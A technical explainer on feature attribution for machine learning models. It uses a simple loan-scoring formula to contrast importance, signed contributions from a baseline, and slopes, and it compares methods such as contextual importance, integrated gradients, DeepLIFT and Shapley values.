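# Signed Feature Attributions and Their Baselines: What They Tell a User

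## Two questions about a refused loan

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a computer model's outputs one at a time. A model here is any fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output, from a one-line formula to a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The inputs are called features. They might be income and debts for a bank's model, or pixels for a model that classifies images. An attribution method gives each feature a number, and these numbers are usually shown in a bar chart with one bar per feature.

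In some methods, those bars show how far a feature could move the output. In others, they show whether the feature's current value raises or lowers the output compared with a reference input, which most authors call the baseline. A feature can therefore have a long bar in one chart and no bar in the other, for the same person and model, even when both charts are correct.

A very small lending model is enough to show this. A lender scores applicants with the formula

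score = 20 + 50 × income + 30 × history − 20 × debt

where history stands for the applicant's credit history and every feature runs on a scale from 0 to 1. The pass mark is 65. One applicant has an income of 0.6, a history of 0.5 and a debt of 0.5, which gives 20 + 30 + 15 − 10 = 55, and the lender refuses the loan. Real credit models are more complicated. With this one the reader can check every figure by hand, and nobody can blame a disagreement between two explanations on the obscurity of the model.

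### How far could each feature move the score?

If the applicant's history and debt stay fixed while income rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from 25 to 75, a range of 50 points. Varying only history takes the score from 40 to 70, a range of 30. Raising only debt, from zero to its maximum, lowers the score from 65 to 45, a range of 20. This range is the feature's importance. It has no sign, and calculating it requires only the feature's lowest and highest values, not a second applicant.

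Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, makes the same point with a student's average grade. Each course counts towards the average in proportion to its credits. The credits are the importance of the course, because they determine how much a grade in it could shift the average, even before anyone has sat an exam. Främling argues that a course has no "influence" in this calculation until one picks a group of other students to compare with.

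He also mentions refused credit as a case where importance is useful, because it helps an applicant see which criteria could most affect the decision, if the applicant can improve them at all. That condition matters because a range of 50 points for income describes the formula and doesn't show that this applicant can earn more.

### Which way does each feature push?

We can also compare the refused applicant with the average applicant, who has an income of 0.5, a history of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4, and scores 52. The refused applicant scores 3 points more. Where do the 3 points come from?

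Income is 0.1 above the average, and at 50 points per unit that is worth +5. History is exactly average and adds nothing. Debt is 0.1 above the average and costs 2 points. These are the signed contributions of the three features, +5, 0 and −2, and they add up to the difference of 3. For any formula of this straight-line kind the rule is

contribution = weight × (present value − baseline value)

and Främling gives the same expression for the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model, with the feature's average in the place of the baseline value. Curved models and models whose features interact need more elaborate recipes, among them Shapley values in their general form and integrated gradients, but those too divide up the difference between two outputs.

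History could move the score by 30 points, but its contribution is zero because the applicant and the average applicant happen to be alike on this feature. An applicant who matched the average on every feature would get three zeros and learn nothing about the model. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) calls this outcome a "null explanation". Främling's 2023 paper gives an example with the function 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄. When every feature is at its average of 0.5, the true contributions are all zero, while the importances equal the weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

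The loan figures can be misread in a second way, because the average applicant, with 52 points, would not get the loan either. The contributions explain the applicant's 3-point lead over the average, but the lender refused the loan because the applicant fell 10 points short of the pass mark. Reading "debt −2" as the reason for the refusal confuses these two gaps, since with average debt the applicant would score 57 and still fail. A different baseline would produce different contributions, and some baselines suit a refused applicant's question much better than the average does.

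None of this makes importance the better measure. Someone may reasonably ask why this applicant scored higher than the average one, and the figures 50, 30 and 20 don't explain the difference. Främling therefore goes too far in arguing that influence, his word for the signed contribution, is inadequate for explaining outcomes even when the model is simple.

### The slope, a third quantity

Suppose the applicant's income rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The score goes up by half a point, a rate of 50 points per unit of income. This rate is the slope, or sensitivity, of the score with respect to income. It describes the effect of a small change from the applicant's current income, and it doesn't depend on a baseline or on a lowest or highest value. The slope is +30 for history and −20 for debt.

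| | Income | History | Debt | Unit | What one must choose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 50 | 30 | 20 | points | a range for each feature |
| Signed contribution | +5 | 0 | −2 | points | a baseline |
| Sensitivity (slope) | +50 | +30 | −20 | points per unit of the feature | nothing beyond the unit |

Apart from the minus sign, the slopes match the importances only because this formula is a straight line in each feature and every scale has length 1. If the income scale stands for 0 to 100,000 dollars and income is measured in dollars instead, the slope drops to 0.0005 points per dollar, while the importance stays at 50 points and the contribution at +5. The measures also differ if the lender stops counting income above 0.55. At 0.6, a small raise then makes no difference, so the slope is zero, but income can still move the score by 27.5 points, and its contribution against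 the average applicant is +2.5.

The sign of a slope also means something different from the sign of a contribution. The slope for debt is −20 for every applicant, so more debt always lowers the score. But if an applicant's debt is 0.3, it contributes +2, because it is below the average of 0.4.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which slopes and contributions rank the same two things in opposite orders. Someone puts money into two investments, x₁ and x₂, and a linear model predicts the total capital after ten years:

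C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The slopes are 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so an extra dollar grows to $1.05 in x₁ and to $10 in x₂. A person with a dollar to spare should therefore put it into x₂, however much is already in either account. Now suppose that x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, which gives a predicted capital of $115,000. Relative to a baseline of no investment, x₁ contributes $105,000 and x₂ contributes $10,000. (The paper gives the contribution of x₂ as $1,000. This must be a slip, because 10 × 1,000 is 10,000 and only that figure fits the total.) So x₁ contributes far more than x₂, even though its slope is smaller. Importance cannot be computed here, because that requires a range for each investment and the example sets no limit on how much a person could invest.

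Ancona and colleagues conclude that slopes are for working out how to change the input to get a desired change in the output, and contributions are for describing how a feature's presence affects the output.

The rankings can also reverse in a curved model, where the slope changes from place to place. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both features are 0. The slope there is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the paper assigns the whole output of 1 to X₂, because sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1. This counts the full value of each term as its feature's contribution, which amounts to a comparison with an input where both terms are zero, such as X₁ = 0 and X₂ = π/2. Against a baseline of (0, 0), the point being explained, both contributions would be zero. The contributions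 therefore depend on a baseline, even when none is stated.

Mamalakis and colleagues also suggest looking at the units. A slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. If switching a feature from dollars to thousands of dollars would change its bar on an unlabelled chart, the bar shows a slope.

### Decision theory and gradients

The split between importance and influence comes from decision theory. In multi-attribute utility theory, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, the value of an option is a weighted sum. Each attribute has a weight for how much it counts and a separate score between 0 and 1 for how good the option is on that attribute. Neither involves a comparison with an average option.

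Främling carried this idea over to the explanation of models under the name Contextual Importance and Utility. He says he first presented it in 1992 and stated it formally in 1996, although *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022) dates the original proposal to 1995. The setting was decision support, where a person has to weigh several criteria at once. The application in *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks*, a paper from those years, is choosing locations with an environmental impact. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* reports that most researchers of the time who wanted to explain a neural network tried to extract readable rules from it, and that no paper on Främling's method appeared between 1996 and 2019.

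Slopes and contributions reached the field mostly through people who worked on neural networks. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) mapped what mattered to a network in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*. The slope, or gradient, is an obvious thing to try because the software that trains a network already computes gradients. Simonyan and colleagues made it popular for images in 2014 by colouring each pixel according to the absolute value of its slope. Ancona and colleagues left that method out of their comparison because taking the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

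In 2016 Shrikumar and co-authors multiplied the slope by the input itself, at first to get sharper pictures. Ancona and colleagues see a more basic reason to multiply, which is that it turns a rate into an amount measured from a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients followed in 2017 and left the choice of baseline to the user. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, spread through the field after Lundberg and Lee built their SHAP method on them, also in 2017.

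### Words that change meaning between papers

People from all these backgrounds now publish side by side but do not share a vocabulary. Främling complains that most authors use "effect", "influence", "significance" and "importance" interchangeably, and he counts Lundberg and Lee among those who call a signed contribution an importance. Mamalakis and colleagues use "feature importance" as the general term and treat slopes and contributions as two ways of estimating it. In much of machine learning, a feature is important if shuffling its values across the data set increases the model's errors. *Context, Utility and Influence of an Explanation* (2023) uses "importance" for the priorities of the person who decides, and "influence" for the effect of an attribute on the overall result, with no baseline in the definition. A reader who applies that definition of "influence" to Främling's papers will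 misread them.

The terms "local" and "global" cause more confusion. Ancona and colleagues call a slope local because it concerns tiny changes around the input, and a contribution global because it compares the input with a baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues, following common usage, call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it covers all the samples. The +5 for the applicant's income is therefore global by the first definition and local by the second.

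In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, a paper on language models, Bastings and Filippova (2020) propose "sensitivity" for what the slope measures and "saliency" for the effect each word actually has on the prediction. These terms are sensible, but they conflict with earlier usage, because the saliency maps of 2014 show slopes and would be sensitivity maps under these definitions.

Even the term "baseline" is unsettled. Främling prefers "reference level" because "baseline" has other uses. In work with Shapley values, the reference is often an output, the model's average over the training data, rather than an input. The distinction makes no difference for the loan formula, because the average of all applicants' scores equals the score of the average applicant, 52. In a nonlinear model the two can differ.

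From here on, each term has one meaning. The baseline is always an input, such as the average applicant. Importance is how far the output could move if the feature varied over its range, and it is never negative. A signed contribution is the share of the difference between the output and the baseline's output that a method assigns to one feature, and this report uses that name even where a paper calls the number an influence or an importance. Completeness means that the signed contributions add up to that difference, as +5, 0 and −2 add up to 3; it is also called efficiency or summation to delta. Sensitivity is the slope at the input being explained, with its sign unless someone has taken the absolute value. "Local" and "global" have no fixed meaning, so this report uses plain descriptions instead, such as "for one applicant" or "for a small change".

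## Measuring how much a feature could change the output

A lender with one application and the scoring formula, and no other applicants to compare it with, can still measure how the score responds to each feature. The quickest measurement is the slope. For a model f, the slope for feature i is the partial derivative

slope = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

at the input in question, with all other features fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per feature. Software that trains neural networks gets the whole list from a single backward pass through the network. Someone who can run a model but not look inside it can raise one feature by a small amount h, run the model again and divide the change in output by h.

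*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as a network's natural counterpart to the coefficients of a linear model. In the loan formula, the slopes that make up the gradient equal the coefficients, +50, +30 and −20 points per unit. In a network, the slopes change from input to input, and each describes the network's behaviour only very close to one input. A slope also depends on the feature's unit, so ranking features by slope makes more sense for pixels, which share one brightness scale, than for income in dollars and credit history in years.

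Many gradient pictures show absolute values. In the loan example, this turns −20 into 20, so the chart no longer shows the applicant that more debt lowers the score. The absolute slope still describes only the effect of a tiny change, even though it looks like a measure of importance because it is never negative.

### Flat stretches

Take the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

In one example, a model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to argue that slopes make poor attributions. They require that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. They call this requirement "Sensitivity", which is confusing because many other authors use that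 word for the slope, which fails the requirement.

The zero is correct as a slope, as it was for the lender who stops counting income above 0.55. But if x can range from 0 to 2, its importance is 1, which is the function's entire output range.

Flat stretches are common. Many classifiers pass their result through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p, and every slope then contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the slopes shrink as p approaches 0 or 1. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients of image networks highlight irrelevant features for this kind of reason. Decision trees, whose output moves in steps, have a slope of zero almost everywhere. The same is true of the lender's decision if we explain "accept or refuse" instead of the score. All three slopes are then zero for the refused applicant, even though raising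 income from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring the score to 65 and reverse the refusal.

### Contextual importance and contextual utility

Främling's method varies a feature over its whole range instead of nudging it. The other features keep the values they have for the person in question, which is why he calls the results contextual. For each feature, one finds the lowest and highest output that it can produce, and then computes

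contextual importance = (highest − lowest) / (the model's whole output range)

contextual utility = (present output − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The worst possible applicant, with no income, no history and maximum debt, scores 0, and the best possible scores 100. The whole output range is therefore 100 points. For the refused applicant, who has 55:

| | Lowest score | Highest score | Importance | Utility | Room left to gain |
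|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 points |
| History | 40 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 points |
| Debt | 45 | 65 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 points |

The room left is the highest score minus the present one, or importance × (1 − utility) × 100. Främling draws it as a pale bar whose length is the importance, with a solid bar covering the fraction given by the utility. The uncovered part is the room left. Income has the best utility of the three and still has the most room, because its range is so wide. (Whether this applicant can earn more is a separate question, which the bar leaves open.)

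Utility describes how good the output is, and a large feature value can have a low utility. An applicant with a debt of 0.3 has a debt utility of 0.7. *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) gives the example (√x₁ + x₂²)/2 at the point (0.1, 0.2). Both features have an importance of 0.5, but x₁ has a utility of 0.316 and x₂, although larger, has a utility of only 0.04. Utility also depends on who is judging the output. If a model predicts house prices, a seller wants a high output and a buyer wants a low one, so the buyer's utility is 1 minus the seller's, while the importance is the same for both.

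Importance and slope can give very different impressions of a curved model. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* uses the sombrero-shaped function sin(r)/r, where r is the distance from the centre, and examines the point (−7.5, −1.5). By the paper's figures, varying x₁ from −10 to 10 moves the output between −0.217 and 0.664, while the function's full range is −0.217 to 1. That gives x₁ an importance of 0.724 and, with a present output of 0.128, a utility of 0.392. Differentiating the formula gives a slope of only about −0.01 for x₁. Raising x₁ a little therefore lowers the output slightly, but raising it to 0 increases the output to 0.664.

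### Finding the lowest and highest output

For the loan formula, two runs per feature are enough, because the extremes lie at the ends of each scale. In general nobody knows where they lie, and the software has to search. The Python package that Främling described in 2024 builds a set of trial inputs for this purpose:

1. It lists every combination of values for the categorical features under study, such as a passenger's cabin class.
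2. It lists every combination of minimum and maximum for the numerical ones.
3. It combines the two lists.
4. If this gives fewer inputs than the user asked for (100 by default), it adds random values from within the ranges.
5. It adds the present input.

The package then runs the model on all of them and keeps the lowest and highest outputs. It uses the training data only to look up each feature's range, which a user can supply directly instead.

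If the output only ever rises or only ever falls along a feature, this procedure finds the exact extremes. Otherwise, it can miss a narrow peak in the middle. If the peak covers 1% of the feature's range, about a hundred random values will all miss it more than a third of the time. Missing a peak always makes the output's range look too small, so a low importance from a jagged model is worth rechecking with more samples.

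The denominator is the whole output range, which for a classifier is usually 0 to 1. For a model that predicts an amount, Främling suggests using the lowest and highest outputs in the training set. Suppose the lender's past applicants all scored between 35 and 75. Income's importance is then 50/40, or 1.25, although the maximum is supposed to be 1. Främling reads a value above 1 as a possible sign that the model is unstable, but here the formula is sound and the past applicants didn't include the extremes. The choice of denominator doesn't affect the ranking of the features, because every feature's importance is divided by the same number.

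### How a reference level comes back in

Importance and utility have no sign. To get bars that point up or down, Främling combines them into a third number:

contextual influence = importance × (utility − 0.5)

The 0.5 is a reference level that serves the same purpose as a baseline in other methods. For the refused applicant, the influences are 0.05, 0 and 0, or +5, 0 and 0 points. Comparison with the average applicant gave +5, 0 and −2. Only the figure for debt differs. A debt of 0.5 gives an output exactly halfway between the worst and best that changing debt could give, but it is worse than the average debt of 0.4.

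In a straight-line model like this one, using a constant 0.5 compares the applicant with someone in the middle of every scale, who scores 50. Främling presents the constant as an advantage because it means "averagely good" whatever the data. But it also ignores what is usual among applicants, so if most had an income of 0.8, this applicant's 0.6 would still get +5.

Other constants are possible. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, suggest 0 for a system that detects intruders, where every warning sign can only add to the suspicion. In his 2024 paper Främling replaces 0.5 with the average output of the data set, so as to have the same reference value as SHAP. The average score of 52 corresponds to 0.52, and the loan shows that this matches the total but not the way it is divided:

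| Reference level | Income | History | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every feature | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.52 for every feature | +4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +3 |
| Each feature's own average utility (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | +5 | 0 | −2 | +3 |

With 0.52, the contributions correctly add up to the applicant's 3-point lead over the average, but history gets −0.6 even though the applicant's history is exactly average. Only the last row reproduces the comparison with the average applicant, because a single number for all features cannot replace a baseline that has a separate value for each.

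Published influence values can also differ in scale, so they are not always directly comparable. An earlier definition multiplies the result by 2 so that it ranges from −1 to 1. Främling's 2023 formula omits the 2, but his results for a Titanic passenger still include it. For a feature with importance 0.334 and utility 0, he reports −0.334, while the formula gives −0.167.

### When either feature would be enough

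Suppose a lender accepts anyone who has a steady salary or a guarantor. This is the OR function, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. An applicant who has both, at (1, 1), would still get the loan if either one were removed. Each input therefore has an importance of 0, as Främling's table for the function shows, and the utilities are undefined because the formula divides by zero. A user who saw a chart of these results could conclude that nothing about the applicant mattered.

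The reply is to vary both inputs together, which gives them a joint importance of 1 because the output can then go from 0 to 1. Shapley values, with (0, 0) as the baseline, would give each input half the credit. The definition allows groups of any size, and Främling proves that a group is always at least as important as any of its members.

This answers the objection for two inputs, but a model with 20 features has 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. The features that need testing together are also the ones that look unimportant alone. Främling's answer is to group features by subject. Patil and Främling do this for a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. They combine ticket price and cabin class into "wealth", and the two counts of relatives aboard into "family". For an eight-year-old boy, "family" has an importance of 0.498 and its two parts have 0.256 and 0.244,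 so the group shows little that the parts don't. But for houses, where many of the 80 features overlap, Främling reports that features can look minor alone and matter a good deal together.

Joint importance can also be well below the sum of the individual importances. In Främling's 2020 test on iris flowers, sepal length and sepal width have importances of 0.309 and 0.278 for the species virginica, but a joint importance of only 0.399. So importances have no counterpart to completeness. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, says the method takes interactions between features into account. This is true in the sense that each importance depends on the values of the other features, but an interaction like the one in the OR function shows up only if someone varies the right features together.

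### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Setting one feature to its extreme values while holding the others fixed can produce combinations that no real person has. Some are impossible. For example, if a form stores a person's region in several yes-or-no columns, a random change can mark the person as being in two regions. Other combinations are possible but so rare that the model never learned to handle them.

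To deal with this, Främling suggests using a model whose output stays within bounds for any input, discarding trial inputs that lie too far from the training data, or deliberately keeping the strange inputs to look for faults in the model. In the later papers he treats the problem as harmless for models that stay within bounds, such as random forests, which average many decision trees. This understates the problem, because a forest can return a probability of 0.8 for an impossible passenger just as it can for a real one, and if 0.8 is the highest output in the search, it sets the length of the bar.

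Discarding strange inputs deals with the cause, but it requires choosing which range of inputs to keep. If nobody with a history of 0.5 has an income below 0.3 or above 0.8, varying income within those limits moves the applicant's score only from 40 to 65, and the importance of income falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Both figures are right for their range, so a chart should state which range it uses. Främling points out that Shapley values and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input, have the same problem when they alter inputs at random.

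*CID* (2025) avoids the full range in another way, by deriving importance for one input from counterfactuals, which are altered inputs, as in "if Peter earned 10,000 more per year, he would get the loan". It describes the choice between importance methods as an ongoing scientific debate.

### Importance over a whole data set

Each importance so far applies to one applicant. Developers often want a single ranking of features for the whole model, and "importance" then has other meanings.

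The usual measure is permutation importance, which is how much the model's errors increase when we shuffle a feature's column. Unlike contextual importance, it requires the correct answers, so we can't calculate it for the loan formula without knowing who repaid. If income turned out to have no bearing on repayment, shuffling it would not make the predictions worse, but income could still move the score by up to 50 points.

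In 2018, Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed an alternative measure of a feature's importance, the average of its absolute Shapley values across everyone in the data. Främling argues that averaging Shapley values cannot yield an importance, because each one is a signed contribution that measures how a feature's current value compares with the average. He would average the contextual importances instead.

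He compared the three on a linear function with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all of them recovered the weights. This was an easy case because his data covered every feature's scale in the same even steps. For a linear model, a feature's average absolute Shapley value is its absolute weight times its average distance from its mean. Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have an income of 0.4 and half 0.6, while half have no debt and half have 0.8. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but income now gets 50 × 0.1 = 5 points and debt gets 20 × 0.4 = 8, so debt ranks above income. Contextual importance still ranks income higher, 0.5 to 0.2, because the lender's formula hasn't changed.

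On the Titanic data the methods did part ways. Främling trained a random forest on passenger records and averaged each measure over 50 runs. Each run of contextual importance and of the Shapley values used 500 randomly chosen people. These are the results for the four leading features, as shares of the total for all seven:

| | Contextual importance | Shapley values without sign | Permutation importance |
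|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Cabin class | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Ticket price | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Främling writes that all three methods agree on the order, but cabin class ranks slightly above gender by contextual importance. He finds the value of 0.48 surprisingly high.

This is less surprising given how people are spread over a feature's values. Take a yes-or-no feature that shifts the output by R. If half the people have each value, everyone is R/2 away from the average, and the average absolute Shapley value is 0.5R. If only 5% have the favourable value, it drops to 0.095R. Contextual importance is the same in both cases because it ignores how many people have each value. Every passenger is at one end or the other for gender, whereas much of the effect age can have in the model probably comes from early childhood, and there were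 few small children aboard.

The same reasoning probably explains a larger gap in Främling's other data set, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains have a share of 30% by contextual importance and 14% by Shapley values, and most people in the data have no capital gains. For marital status, which divides people far more evenly, the shares are 10% and 23%. Främling calls that 23% difficult to explain. Averaged Shapley values measure how much a feature separates the people in the data, which a developer may well want to know, but he is right that they do not measure how far the feature could move the output.

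Permutation importance gives gender a share of 0.24, which seems to support Främling, but the permutation figures are doubtful. In the income data, race has a share of 0.0% by both of the other methods, so the model apparently doesn't use it. Shuffling an unused column cannot increase the errors, yet race has a permutation share of 7.6%. Most likely, the shares were calculated from all the errors after shuffling, most of which were there before, instead of from the increase. If we take the lowest permutation share in the Titanic data, 0.089, as the part due to those earlier errors and subtract it from every feature, gender's share of the remainder is about 0.41, which is closer to the Shapley figure than to Främling's.

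## Computing signed contributions from a baseline

To compute signed contributions, one runs the model on the input x and on the baseline x′, then divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. For the refused applicant and the average applicant, the difference is 55 − 52 = 3 points. Five methods of dividing it are common, and they give different answers on most models.

They agree on the loan formula, so many of the calculations below use a second function, f = x₁·x₂², at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). (Kinetic energy is half this function, with x₁ as the mass and x₂ as the speed.) The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Changing only one feature from its baseline leaves the output at 0, so it isn't obvious how to divide the 1 between them.

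### Occlusion

The most direct method is to put one feature back to its baseline value, leave the others alone and see how far the output drops:

contribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

The name comes from work on images. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Ancona and colleagues replace features with zero, which is the usual choice when the user doesn't set a baseline.

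In the example, f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 0, so removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, and occlusion gives each feature a contribution of 1. The contributions sum to 2, twice the difference between the output and the baseline's output, so occlusion doesn't satisfy completeness. The sum can also be too small. For the lender who accepts either a steady salary or a guarantor, occlusion gives each feature a contribution of 0 when an applicant has both, although the output differs from the baseline's by 1.

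Occlusion works on any model one can run, but it needs an extra run for every feature, which is slow for images. The result also depends on how much of the input one removes at a time. In a photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, occlusion highlighted the main subject only when they used larger grey patches.

### Gradient × input

This method needs a single gradient calculation:

contribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

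At (1, 1) the slope is x₂² = 1 for x₁ and 2x₁x₂ = 2 for x₂. The contributions are therefore 1 and 2, which add up to 3.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation follows the tangent at the input back to zero. The formula fixes the baseline at zero, so to compare with another baseline x′, the user has to replace xᵢ with xᵢ − xᵢ′.

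The tangent overshoots here because the function is curved. For a polynomial whose terms all have degree k, the gradient × input contributions add up to k times the output, so for x₁·x₂² they add up to three times the output. Where the function is flat, every contribution is zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out another oddity with a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). As x rises past 10, its contribution jumps from 0 to just over 10, although the output is still close to 0.

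Gradient × input satisfies completeness for linear models. It also satisfies completeness for networks built from ReLUs, which are units of the form max(0, z), if the network has no constant terms. This second case follows from equivalences that Ancona and colleagues prove between gradient × input and other methods. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is therefore slightly too strict when it states that gradient × input satisfies completeness only for linear models.

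The hidden zero baseline can determine a contribution's sign. For the refused applicant, gradient × input gives +30 for income, +15 for history and −10 for debt. These add up to 35, which is how many more points the applicant scores than someone with no income, history or debt, who scores 20. If the lender stores "freedom from debt", 1 − debt, in place of debt, the formula becomes 50 × income + 30 × history + 20 × freedom from debt, and every applicant keeps the same score. But the third contribution is now +10, because the zero baseline for that feature means maximum debt.

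### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids relying on the slope at one point. It takes the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α. The slope for x₁ is α², which averages 1/3, and the slope for x₂ is 2α², which averages 2/3. Each feature changes by 1, so its contribution equals its average slope, and the two contributions add up to 1.

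The contributions always add up to the output difference. Each small step along the line from x′ to x changes the output by the sum, over the features, of slope times step. Adding all the steps gives f(x) − f(x′), and each feature's contribution is its part of that sum. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is flat at x = 2, but on the line from 0 to 2 its slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives the full output of 1.

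A computer replaces the integral by an average over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300. Ten points at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 give 0.385 and 0.77 in the example, a total of 1.155. A hundred points bring the total down to 1.015. Comparing the total with the true difference is therefore a cheap way to find out whether one has used enough points. (Taking the middle of each interval helps a lot: ten midpoints already give 0.9975.)

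The user must supply the formula's baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models, and Sarpong and Commey report that zero is the default in many implementations. The method depends on useful slopes, so it doesn't suit decision trees.

### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, works through a network unit by unit:

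1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline, and record the value of every unit in both runs.
2. For each nonlinear unit with one input, divide the change in its output by the change in its input. This ratio is the unit's multiplier, and using it is the Rescale rule.
3. For linear steps, use the weight as the multiplier.
4. Multiply along each path from a feature to the output, and add up the paths.
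5. Multiply the result by xᵢ − xᵢ′.

The lender who wants a salary or a guarantor can use the small network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which Shrikumar and colleagues also use as an example. For an applicant with both, the nonlinear unit's input is −1 and its output is 0. At the baseline (0, 0), its input and output are both 1. The multiplier is therefore (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2. Each feature's path also passes through two weights of −1, whose product is 1, so each feature contributes 1/2. The contributions add up to 1, which matches the change in y from the baseline, although every slope at this input is zero.

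DeepLIFT takes one backward pass, which makes it much faster than integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues describe it as an approximation of integrated gradients that averages the slope of each unit separately instead of the slope of the whole network. In most of their tests, the two methods gave very similar results. The user has to choose the baseline, which is again usually zero.

The Rescale rule covers units with one input, so it doesn't apply to the multiplication in x₁·x₂². For such operations, Ancona and colleagues follow the public DeepLIFT code and use the ordinary gradient. The contributions then depend on how the function is implemented. If the network squares x₂ in one unit and multiplies the result by x₁, the contributions are 1 and 1. If it computes x₁·x₂·x₂, they are 1 and 2. If it builds the product from squares, using ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, every nonlinear unit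 has one input and the contributions are 1/2 and 1/2, the only result of the three that satisfies completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues reject DeepLIFT because it can give different explanations for two networks with identical outputs. Multiplication is common in real networks. Recurrent networks, for example, process text word by word and multiply signals in their gates, and Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results on them.

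### Shapley values with one baseline

Suppose all the features start at their baseline values and we switch them to their present values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the output. The result depends on the order, so we average over every possible order. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this Baseline Shapley. Written over sets instead of orders, with n features, it is

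contribution of feature i = Σ over S of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and f(S) is the output with the features in S at their present values and the rest at baseline. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

The two features in the example can change in only two orders. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at f(1, 0) = 0, and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ changes first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 1. Each feature's average contribution is 1/2. Every order begins at f(x′) and ends at f(x), so the contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

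Twenty features give about a million sets S to run, so software usually samples the orders for larger models, although decision trees allow an exact shortcut. The definition has no default baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) report in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that researchers working on neural networks often set the absent features to zero. SHAP software commonly averages the results over many baselines from a background sample.

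These are the results for x₁·x₂² at (1, 1):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total (should be 1) | Baseline if the user sets none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 | usually zero, or a grey patch |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 | 3 | always zero |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | none in the formula, often zero in software |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1, 1 or 1/2 | 1, 2 or 1/2 | 2, 3 or 1 | none in the formula, often zero in practice |
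| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | none in the formula, often zero for networks |

The meaning of zero also depends on how the images are scaled. In the images of handwritten digits that Shrikumar and colleagues used, zero is the background. Ancona and colleagues rescaled the same kind of images so that the background is −1 and the pen stroke is 1, which makes zero a mid-grey that appears in neither the background nor the stroke.

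### Why the methods agree on the loan

For a linear model, all five methods reduce to weight × (value − baseline), provided they share a baseline. Take the refused applicant's income of 0.6 and the average of 0.5:

- Occlusion resets income to 0.5. The score drops from 55 to 50, so the contribution is 5.
- Gradient × (input − baseline) gives 50 × 0.1 = 5.
- In integrated gradients the slope is 50 all along the line, so its average is 50, and 50 × 0.1 is 5.
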